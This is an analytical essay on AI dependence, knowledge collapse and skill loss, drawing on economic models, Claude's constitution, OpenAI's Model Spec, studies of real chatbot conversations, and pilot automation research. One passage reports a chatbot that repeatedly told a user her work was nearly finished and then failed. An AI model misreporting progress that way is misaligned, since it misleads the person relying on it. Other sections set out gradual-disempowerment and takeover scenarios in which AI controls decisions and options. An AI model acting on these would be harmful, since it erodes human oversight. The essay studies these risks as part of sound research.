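Le also considers people who check what the AI tells them and work out the answer themselves when it is wrong. Earlier work on cultural evolution showed that a population that copies in this way does better than one without copying, because each check brings in new information. This is calibrated reliance in the demanding, answer-by-answer sense, and it benefits everyone here if others can learn from the checks. But checking takes effort, and *Cognitive Debt* (2026), another economic model, treats a population's ability to scrutinise AI output as a public good.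 A person who stops practising that skill doesn't take into account the loss to everyone else.

### Why welfare peaks, and why pooling helps

In the small community, long-run success peaks when the AI's advice is of middling quality. More accurate advice directly prevents mistakes, but this benefit shrinks as the advice improves because fewer mistakes remain. Meanwhile, the harm from losing general knowledge grows as that knowledge becomes scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know at the start, welfare has a single peak and declines as accuracy increases beyond it. Welfare here means a cohort's success minus a penalty for its effort, once the community has reached a steady state.

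More accurate AI is not always worse, although Kallel and El Louadi point out that popular summaries have turned the finding into that claim. In the larger community, better advice raises long-run success up to the row for 78%.

The two communities in the table also show why pooling helps. When more people can use what each person learns, the same effort produces more general knowledge, which makes further learning more worthwhile. The community can then have a more accurate AI without its general knowledge collapsing. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that more pooling raises welfare whenever a steady state with general knowledge exists. But the highest AI accuracy a community can have without collapse grows only with the logarithm of its size, so pooling alone may not keep up with fast-improving AI.

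MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) lists public forums, professional networks and open repositories as ways to pool knowledge. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, doubts that markets will pay for them, because firms can sell predictions about a particular customer more easily than verified common knowledge. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and other civic bodies to do this work. An institution could start by counting published case reports and shared solutions in promotion decisions, which would give people a career reason to share what they learn.

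AI itself could pool people's knowledge, but this may not help if the AI has already influenced what people believe. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that trains on people's beliefs and then influences them. In this model, if a single global AI retrains too quickly, it mostly learns from views it has already shaped, and no way of weighting its training data reliably improves on having no AI. Separate AIs, each trained on data from one community or topic, do improve learning. The theorem that pooling always helps therefore applies to what people have found out independently. A company that feeds everyone's AI-influenced opinions into one system may not get the same benefit.

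### A moratorium and a cap on accuracy

If AI can be too accurate, a regulator could reduce its accuracy by adding random noise to its advice. Acemoglu and colleagues consider doing this in two phases. First, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (in their model, AI that gives personalised advice) would force people to learn for themselves until general knowledge recovered. Then a permanent cap would keep accuracy at the level that maximises long-run welfare.

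The MIT Stone Center's summary says a two-phase policy, a moratorium followed by a cap, is generally necessary, which is a stronger claim than the original result. A community that still has plenty of general knowledge can skip the moratorium and go straight to the cap. If it has lost too much knowledge to recover even without AI, a moratorium won't help.

The policy worsens people's decisions now to benefit later cohorts. Suppose the small community has just gained access to the AI that corresponds to 78% in the first column of the table. Without regulation, the first cohort succeeds 77% of the time. A moratorium would reduce this to 60%, and a cap at the 68% level would reduce it to 68%. The cap would leave the first five cohorts worse off and all later ones better off. In medicine, some of the extra failures would be missed diagnoses. People who can't afford a human doctor or financial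 adviser, and have only the AI to ask, would probably lose the most.

The researchers' criterion gives these losses no weight because it compares policies by average welfare over an infinite future. Any temporary phase counts for nothing in that average, so a hundred-year moratorium scores as well as a one-year one. Ignoring the short term is the reverse of the short-sighted manager's error in Caosun and Aral's model, and it is no easier to defend. A regulator who gives some weight to people alive today would want a shorter moratorium or a looser cap, and might want no moratorium or cap at all.

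Enforcing a cap would also be hard. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that a country acting alone would fall behind others. They think limits within single professions are more feasible, since some professions already regulate how their members give advice. But the model requires only that people keep learning, and a hospital could achieve that without a cap by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

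### Experts and people who learn for its own sake

Everyone in the model makes the same calculation and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap and that some older experts work mainly to preserve and pass on knowledge. Robbins compares them to women past childbearing age, who over human evolution helped provide for their families and teach the young. AI advice doesn't weaken these experts' motive to teach, because they aren't learning to solve a problem of their own. If they contribute a steady amount whatever others do, general knowledge can't fall to zero.

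The equations support Robbins, and a fairly small group could make a large difference. Suppose dedicated experts in the small community contribute a tenth of what everyone together contributed before AI. With advice at the 78% level, long-run success is then 71% instead of zero, which is above the 60% that people managed without AI. If the experts contribute only a hundredth of that total, long-run success is 55%.

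But if beginners ask the AI instead of working on cases, the supply of experts may eventually run out, as in Catrinescu's simulated firm. Their contribution, which this calculation treats as constant, would then stop. Robbins proposes creating senior positions for people who audit AI output and use the failures they find to improve standards. These positions would give experts useful work, but someone would still have to train their successors.

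*AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, by neosimbionte, points out that people also learn out of curiosity, ambition or love of a craft. In the model, curiosity, like Robbins' experts, adds learning that doesn't depend on its practical reward. This learning helps other people only if those who learn also share what they find. Many people presumably answered questions on Stack Overflow for pleasure, but they need someone to ask, and the number of questions still fell by a quarter. Curiosity also varies between fields, and may sustain knowledge of astronomy better than knowledge of insurance law.

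### Knowledge produced by AI

The basic model assumes that all new general knowledge comes from human effort. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates for itself. They expect such data to contain real discoveries where a computer can check the result, as in games, the search for algorithms and formal mathematical proof. In the extension, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period, so the total never falls to zero. But more accurate AI advice still reduces human effort and leaves the community with less general knowledge than it would otherwise have.

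AI systems now prove major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so the basic model's assumption no longer holds in mathematics. The extension allows for this, but it assumes that AI's advice improves while the amount AI discovers stays fixed. In practice, both have improved together. If AI alone added as much general knowledge as the whole small community did before AI, general knowledge would stay at its old level even if people made no effort, and better advice would be a pure gain. Kallel and El Louadi therefore consider measuring AI's own contribution as urgent as measuring the elasticity of effort. They also suggest that AI could help people share more of what they learn, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report.

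Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but doctors may need years to find out whether a treatment works, and a legal argument has no comparable test. Where checking is slow, AI that learns from its own output can lose knowledge. Le repeatedly trained a simple word-prediction model on text the previous version had written, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 rounds, the training text had lost four-fifths of its rarer words. When 30% of each round's text came from the book itself, the training text lost only a quarter of them. Today's models are much larger and their developers filter the training data, so the exact figures won't apply to them, but they probably still need information from outside the model.

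In the model, new knowledge also reaches everyone automatically. In reality, someone has to understand a proof and teach it before it improves anyone's judgement. If AI makes the discoveries and people stop learning enough to follow them, society's total knowledge may grow while people become less able to decide for themselves.

### Who takes part in a decision

People can also lose control over collective decisions, such as those of a committee, a company or a government. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

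On a five-person panel that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. AI can reduce human control over the panel in three ways.

| What changes | Effect on the panel | What a well-calibrated member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer humans decide, because AI takes over two members' work | Any two of the remaining three people can decide | Judge the AI well while still on the panel, but nothing after losing the seat |
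| AI gains decision power, with votes for two AIs in place of two people | Ten minimal coalitions remain, but only one is all human | Side with the AIs or against them, but not take away their votes |
| AI sets the options by choosing which proposals reach the panel | The votes stay the same | Judge the proposals on the list, but not those left out |

An individual's calibration has the most effect when AI only advises a group and people hold all the votes. Even then, it may not preserve human control. If the AI is nearly always right, well-calibrated members will nearly always follow it, so the AI will in effect make the decisions.

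Control of the options is the hardest to notice. Suppose an AI narrows 100 job applicants down to five. The panel may correctly pick the best of the five and never learn that someone better was among the other 95. Members could ask to see a random sample of the rejected applications, or write down what they are looking for before they see the list. According to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux does something similar, laying out ideas before turning to AI for fear of accepting whatever it suggests.

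Moon and Boudreaux track how many decisive coalitions there are, how small the minimal ones get, and who belongs to them. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could consist of people, so they need to track membership to tell rule by AI from an ordinary dictatorship. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to reverse this end state: the AIs would have to agree to give up control, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly.

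Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override the AI. Overrides are easy to count, but the rate is hard to interpret because it should fall as the AI improves, even if everyone is still paying attention. Moon and Boudreaux recommend a better test, in which organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. They also propose minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Such minimums would address the first two changes in the table, but they would not stop an AI from choosing what the human participants get to consider.

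Moon and Boudreaux describe the danger as gradual disempowerment, in which no single change looks catastrophic. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, create, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. This argument is more speculative than the models of knowledge and voting, and it depends on how far AI replaces human work. But it doesn't require anyone to misjudge an AI. A citizen could accept only good answers all their life and still lose influence because the government no longer depended on their labour or taxes.

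## Claude's constitution and reliance a person would endorse on reflection

Like employers and regulators, an AI company can address dependence on AI, in its case by training its model to respond differently to people who rely on it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its AI model, Claude. It was written mainly for Claude to read, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its standard for acceptable reliance doesn't depend on whether Claude's answers are right.

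### The passage on reliance

Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' wellbeing, so it should not flatter them or encourage reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. They write that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection."

Claude's constitution gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. Relying on Claude is fine in that case, but it may not be if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is against their interest. In another example, someone relies on Claude for emotional support, and Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

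Askell and colleagues also want Claude to serve people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or "imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals". Claude should instead draw on widely accepted ideas about how to be good for someone, such as that fostering isolation is harmful and moralising is disrespectful. Users have a right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Askell and colleagues don't regard withholding help as automatically safe, because the user usually loses something as a result.

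Anthropic has edited the text lightly since January, for example by removing the wish that Claude "be a good person" from one sentence. The version online in late November 2026 still contains the standard for reliance.

### OpenAI's rules on dependence

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec. In its October version, OpenAI (2025) wanted its models to give users the information they need to make their own decisions, but acknowledged that empowering users can conflict with preventing harm. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that version added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. The section has the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, so neither developers nor users can override it.

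Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* explains that OpenAI's models should encourage teenagers to seek trusted offline support when a conversation becomes risky. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers.

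None of the changes OpenAI lists between September 2025 and August 2026 concerns people who use ChatGPT for work and lose a skill. Anthropic's standard can cover these people too, but it is harder to apply because a transcript seldom shows what someone would think of their habit after reflection, while it often shows whether a reply encouraged them to withdraw from their friends.

### Wishes and accuracy

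A person's reliance on an AI meets Anthropic's standard if they would endorse it on reflection. Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting this standard.

| | Person would endorse the habit | Person would not endorse the habit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | A shop owner is glad never to do the accounts again | A trainee who wanted to learn the job copies correct answers |
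| **AI output is sometimes wrong** | A tourist accepts rough translations to save time | A lawyer files a brief with invented citations |

By the usual standard, the trainee is a success and the tourist overrelies whenever a translation is wrong. By the endorsement standard, the trainee is not a success and the tourist does not overrely. The endorsement standard also applies where no output is right or wrong, as with AI companions. It also covers whether a worker who gives up future skill for output today would defend that choice, a question Caosun and Aral's model leaves open.

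Endorsement can't fully replace calibration, because someone might endorse relying on an AI that they wrongly believe is accurate. For reflection to mean much, the person has to know roughly how often the AI is wrong and how using it affects their own skill.

### A junior programmer

Suppose a junior programmer asks Claude for a finished function every working day. The code is correct, and she tests it before using it. After a year she has accepted a couple of hundred correct answers and has never overrelied on it.

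If she plans to leave programming for product design, she would probably endorse the habit, and Claude should just write the code. If she has said she wants to become a senior engineer, Claude has a reason to suggest an alternative, such as outlining an approach and letting her write the function, or writing it and asking her where it might fail. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the few people who questioned the AI's code until they understood it did much better on the quiz than those who just pasted it in, which suggests she could keep most of the convenience and still learn.

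Often she won't have mentioned her goals. Being a junior programmer is some evidence that she wants to improve, since most people in that position want to advance. Claude could write the function and offer in one sentence to explain it, or to let her try the next one first. She can decline in seconds, and her answer is better evidence of what she wants than a guess. If she mentions that a release is due in an hour, Claude can save the offer for later.

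She would also find it hard to reflect well, because she doesn't know how the habit will affect her. Under Huang and Vishnoi's equation, someone who always delegates 90% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.05 if the decay rate is 2, and 0.36 if it is 0.2. Nobody has measured the rate for programming. She also doesn't know whether employers in ten years will still want people who can program unaided. Two people with the same ambitions could think carefully about this and reach different answers.

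### Seeing one conversation at a time

The programmer may start a new conversation every morning. In each one, Claude sees a competent adult making an ordinary request for one function. The habit she might not endorse is spread over hundreds of conversations.

She can address this by stating her goal in each conversation or in saved instructions. Her employer can too, because companies that build products on Claude can give it standing instructions. A company that wanted its juniors to learn could have Claude ask for an attempt before it provides code, much as the designers of the guided maths tutor had it give only hints. But a manager who cares only about this quarter's output could tell Claude to deliver finished code without comment. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a company's reasonable product decisions, so how far ahead the manager is planning may matter more than what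 the programmer wants.

A provider could also give the model access to a person's earlier conversations. This would reveal the habit, but the provider would have to keep a detailed record of what the person asks for, which some people would reasonably refuse.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful reliance in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values.

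To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out the clearly irrelevant ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from no risk to severe risk. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's. The first model removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe risk | Conversations with severe risk | Conversations with signs that it happened |
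|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across their life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk to beliefs. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

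The last column probably understates the harm, because people don't usually return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. Those who did had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The junior programmer would not appear in these figures. The filter removed purely technical conversations, and help with technical tasks counts as no risk on the scale for actions. Sharma and colleagues also count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. For example, they don't count it when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. The low rate for software development is therefore almost no evidence of whether programmers are losing skill.

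The conversations also took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether the published text made a difference. They could serve as a baseline if Anthropic repeats the analysis.

### What users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was still above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but it was well below average when they had apparently acted or judged against their own values.

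The last result partly follows from the method, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret. But the ratings suggest that approval at the time is a poor guide to what people would endorse later. This matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. Typically they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to improve the main one.

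Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations designed to lead an AI to take over from the user. Picking the answers the model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. A company that wants its AI to follow the endorsement standard therefore can't rely on this kind of training signal.

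Moderate and severe risks became more common in the rated conversations over the year. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### When wishes adapt to dependence

Suppose the programmer keeps her habit for five years and then says, after careful thought, that she is happy with it. By then, working alone may be so slow and unpleasant for her that she can hardly imagine choosing it. Her dependence would then be part of the reason she endorses it. The same problem is more extreme for some of the people in Sharma's study. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement still held them, so they would presumably have endorsed relying on the AI.

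One reply is to give weight to what she wanted before the habit formed. If she hoped to become an expert and never decided to give that up, that hope is a good reason to raise the subject. But earlier wishes shouldn't always take priority, because people also change their minds for good reasons, and she may have found that she prefers deciding what to build. Buijsman and colleagues' condition helps here because it requires that she could become aware of the change and judge whether it suits her.

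A person could check whether they endorse their reliance on an AI by working without it for two weeks and then reconsidering. Their endorsement is more convincing if they have recently tried working without the AI and could do so again.

### A provider that profits from use

Anthropic decides what Claude should treat as acceptable reliance, and it also earns money from people who rely on Claude. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude is central to the company's commercial success, which they consider central to its mission. A programmer who can't work without Claude is likely to keep paying for it, so when it is unclear whether she would endorse her reliance on reflection, Anthropic has a financial incentive to assume that she would.

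Askell and colleagues criticise products that serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. They want people to come back to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time users spend without benefiting.

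These are statements of intention, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Evidence about behaviour would be a better reply. Sharma and colleagues published an unflattering result about their own company's product, along with the instructions they gave the rating models. Other companies could use these to repeat the analysis, but outsiders can't easily do so because the companies hold the conversations. An auditor with access could check, for instance, how often Claude offers to explain its code to people who have said they want to learn.

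### The right to delegate

A critic could also object from the other side that a software company has no business judging whether an adult relies on its product too much. People pay others to do their taxes and repair their cars, and nobody asks them to justify it. The programmer may be caring for a sick parent, or saving her energy for a part of the job she likes better, and Claude usually has no information about this. If it wrongly assumes that people ought to learn, it makes the same mistake with a great many of them. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even when this is meant to help.

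This is a strong argument against refusing to write code for someone who asks for it, but a weaker one against offering a choice, because the programmer still decides. Even so, repeating an offer she has declined ten times is nagging, and letting her choose a setting once would respect her more.

The argument is also weaker when a person's reliance on AI can harm others. A surgeon's patients need the surgeon to cope when the AI fails, and in Acemoglu's model everyone is worse off when people stop learning things that others could use. The endorsement standard depends only on what the person relying on the AI would want, so it can't settle those cases.

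### Feeling more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Google funded the study, and four of the nine authors worked there. Participants recorded their experiences in a video diary and then discussed their lives and their AI use for about two hours, which is closer to reflection than rating a response with a thumbs-up.

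People most often said AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. One woman credited it with her higher pay and the respect of her male colleagues. These gains often mattered more to them than the AI's mistakes. A business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with bigger things, including leaving a religious cult.

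Many of the same people worried about becoming dependent but did not plan to change how they used AI. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, and told himself, "You're getting dumb." The interviews don't show whether these people had weighed the risk and accepted it, which would count as endorsement on reflection, or were like the chess players who knew they were asking for too much help and kept asking.

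Confidence seemed to affect how people relied on AI. A salesman who trusted his own judgement switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. A woman who doubted hers kept revising the same work emails because she believed ChatGPT wrote much better than she could. People with unstable lives and little support used AI for the most sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. The people who rely on AI most may therefore have the fewest alternatives to compare it with when they reflect on their reliance.

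Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions. One parent had learned enough about autism services to judge clinicians' expertise. But people generally didn't feel that AI gave them any influence over the labour market, government or technology, and a German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. This fits Kulveit's argument about gradual disempowerment, that people can lose collective influence while each is satisfied with their own use of AI.

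Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. They recruited only current daily users, so their sample excluded people who had tried AI and given it up. The experiments on unaided work also showed that feeling capable is weak evidence of being capable.

### Planning before the AI writes

Designers can also build some reflection into the task. Confidence displays help people judge an answer after the AI gives it, while other tools make people think before the AI answers. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research test of one such tool, a metacognitive scaffold, which is a set of prompts that helps people plan and monitor their own thinking.

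In the experiment, 297 American adults each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work. For the first brief, 153 of them had the scaffold. After typing a request, they used one panel to specify their message, reader and goal, and a second panel helped them break the task into parts. The AI wrote a draft only after these two steps. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

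| | First brief, with scaffold | First brief, control group | Second brief, scaffold removed | Second brief, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Could name the topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4. The scaffold group scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 higher on the second, which are small effects of about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and gave the scaffold group a larger advantage, of more than 0.4 points on both the first and second briefs. But they saw the original formatting, and the scaffold group's briefs had more headings.

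The two groups spent about the same time on the second brief, so a difference in time can't explain the advantage there. People who had used the scaffold also gave the AI clearer instructions, averaging 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the control group.

The memory result is less certain. Only 159 people returned for the test, and they got credit for naming either of the two topics. Even so, fewer than half of the control group could say what they had written about with the AI three days earlier.

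Everyone had the AI for both briefs, so the experiment shows that people got better at directing an AI, not that they would write better alone. A similar scaffold might teach the junior programmer to specify what a function should do and to split up a problem, and those may become the more valuable skills, but she would still get little practice in debugging. Having people try a task before using the AI may preserve unaided skill better. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which students who came up with ideas before consulting an AI did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without it.

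### Whether people would leave it on

People who used the scaffold rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Kewenig and colleagues expect that people would often decline such a tool if it were optional. Users have to make the effort immediately, but they see the benefit only when the work is done, and often only by comparing it with someone else's.

The experiment couldn't test this prediction, because participants couldn't switch the scaffold off. But their behaviour on the second brief supports it. 40% of participants pasted in much of the task's wording as their instructions to the AI, even though the best briefs earned a £20 bonus. Among those who had just used the scaffold, the figure was still 37%.

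The scaffold added 11 minutes to a 16-minute task for a modest improvement, so many people would reasonably switch it off for a routine brief. They might still endorse it for important work, or for work they want to learn from.

They could make that choice in advance. The programmer might decide on a Sunday that on two mornings a week Claude will ask for her plan before it writes any code, and that she can cancel this only from the following week. Like the researcher in Fudenberg and Levine's model, she would gain from a rule that removes the temptation, and the rule wouldn't be paternalistic because she set it herself. Her employer would have to accept slower work on those mornings.

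Better design could also make the scaffold less burdensome. Some participants disliked specifying everything at the start under time pressure, so Kewenig and colleagues suggest spreading the questions throughout the work and explaining why each choice matters. Since the advantage carried over to the next task, the scaffold might need to appear only occasionally. But the second task followed in the same session, so we don't know how soon the effect fades. A longer trial could let people switch the scaffold off, count how many still use it after three months, and check whether they are mostly the people who already planned their work well.

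## Pilots' manual flying and the EU's human oversight rule

If people would switch off a tool that makes them think first, an institution may have to require them to practise. US airlines must have their pilots fly set manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, which keeps their manual flying skills in use. The European Union's AI Act will require certain AI systems to let a person step in and overrule them. That helps only if the person still knows enough to do so well.

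### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness of the situation decline, so both are weakest when they are most needed.

Someone who runs a process by hand practises all day on ordinary cases. Once a machine handles those, the operator only watches, and has to take over when something unusual happens. Unusual cases tend to be harder, so the operator needs more skill than before but has had less practice. A more reliable machine makes this worse, because the operator takes over less often.

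Good calibration may help the operator recognise when to take over, but they also have to be able to do the work.

### Which skills airline pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. They flew into an airport that most of them had never used, with a copilot who followed instructions but didn't point out mistakes.

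To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing which way to steer, and then by hand without that display. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without either aid. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 10% of cases when flying by hand, with or without the display, and in 2% with the autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, though a test of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate loss of skill. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-eye skills as a little rusty but largely intact.

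The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking involved in flying. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error.

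| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Reaching the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Almost every pilot could still use the beacon equipment. They made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

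The researchers also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 followed it away from their assigned altitude, against the guidance on the steering display. When every airspeed reading was false, all 16 noticed again, but 15 kept following the readings until a stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set off at least four stall warnings. The pilots had recognised that something was unreliable, which is the first step in calibrated reliance, but many struggled to work out what to trust instead.

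Casner and colleagues had no earlier tests of these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they can't prove that the pilots had once been better. The contrast between the two kinds of skill is more convincing, because it matches the results of a 1971 experiment. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of position had declined significantly.

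Watching the automation closely might preserve some of these thinking skills. When the computer was navigating, pilots said they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This may mean that inattentive monitoring weakens skills, or that some pilots are less attentive whatever they are doing. Casner and colleagues doubt how far monitoring can improve, since people find it hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

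The office work that people give to AI is mostly thinking. If office workers are like the pilots, thinking skills are the ones they need to practice most often.

### What US airlines have to do

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, has responded with both rules and advice. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) said pilots should at least periodically fly the whole departure and arrival by hand when conditions permit, with the captain deciding case by case whether this is sensible. The FAA advised airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them.

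The current guidance, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), keeps this advice and adds a warning that airlines can harm pilots' skills by requiring too much automation. Pilots may also become good at only a few familiar exercises, so the FAA suggests surprising them, for instance with a visual approach from 20 miles out without the steering display, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. None of this guidance is legally binding, and the European regulator's equivalent, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), was also only a recommendation.

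The binding requirements are in a section of the federal regulations, *Pilots: Extended Envelope Training*. Every 24 months, airline pilots must practise several manoeuvres in an advanced simulator, including slow flight, recovery from a stall, and departures and arrivals under manual control. They must practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. Airlines have had to comply since 2019, and a pilot who hasn't completed the training can't fly for them.

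The required manoeuvres include handling a loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that set off many stall warnings in Casner's test. But two years is a long gap for skills that declined within four months in the 1971 experiment. Pilots get some practice on ordinary flights in between, but how much depends largely on whether airlines follow the advice.

### Whether the guidance worked

In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published an audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, based on visits to nine randomly selected airlines. The FAA had never determined whether its 2013 advice had led pilots to fly by hand more often. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to check the estimate.

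Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it allowed manual flying only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. A pilot who assessed other pilots for the FAA told the auditors that most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

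Pilots' own reports are a poor substitute for data. In a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, cited by the Inspector General, 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores for different manoeuvres without automation ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, on a scale where 4 met the FAA's standard.

The audit came before the 2017 advice, and three years before airlines had to comply with the simulator rule. The Department of Transportation later announced a survey of how airlines had responded to that advice, because no other source could provide the information, but no results appear to be public. In *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), the aviation publisher Halldale reports a survey of just over 20 airlines worldwide. About 30% of the respondents, who were mostly training managers and chief pilots, said they knew little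 about their pilots' manual skills. Some said many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying on ordinary flights. Pilots also avoid it because they fear the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag small deviations.

This is evidence that advice alone often fails to change what airlines do. It is only weak evidence about the simulator rule, which airlines must follow. Crashes are too rare for a change in their number to show quickly whether the rule works. Researchers could learn more by repeating Casner's test with pilots who have trained under the rule.

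### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its main oversight duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. An ordinary chatbot that an accountant uses to draft letters generally does not.

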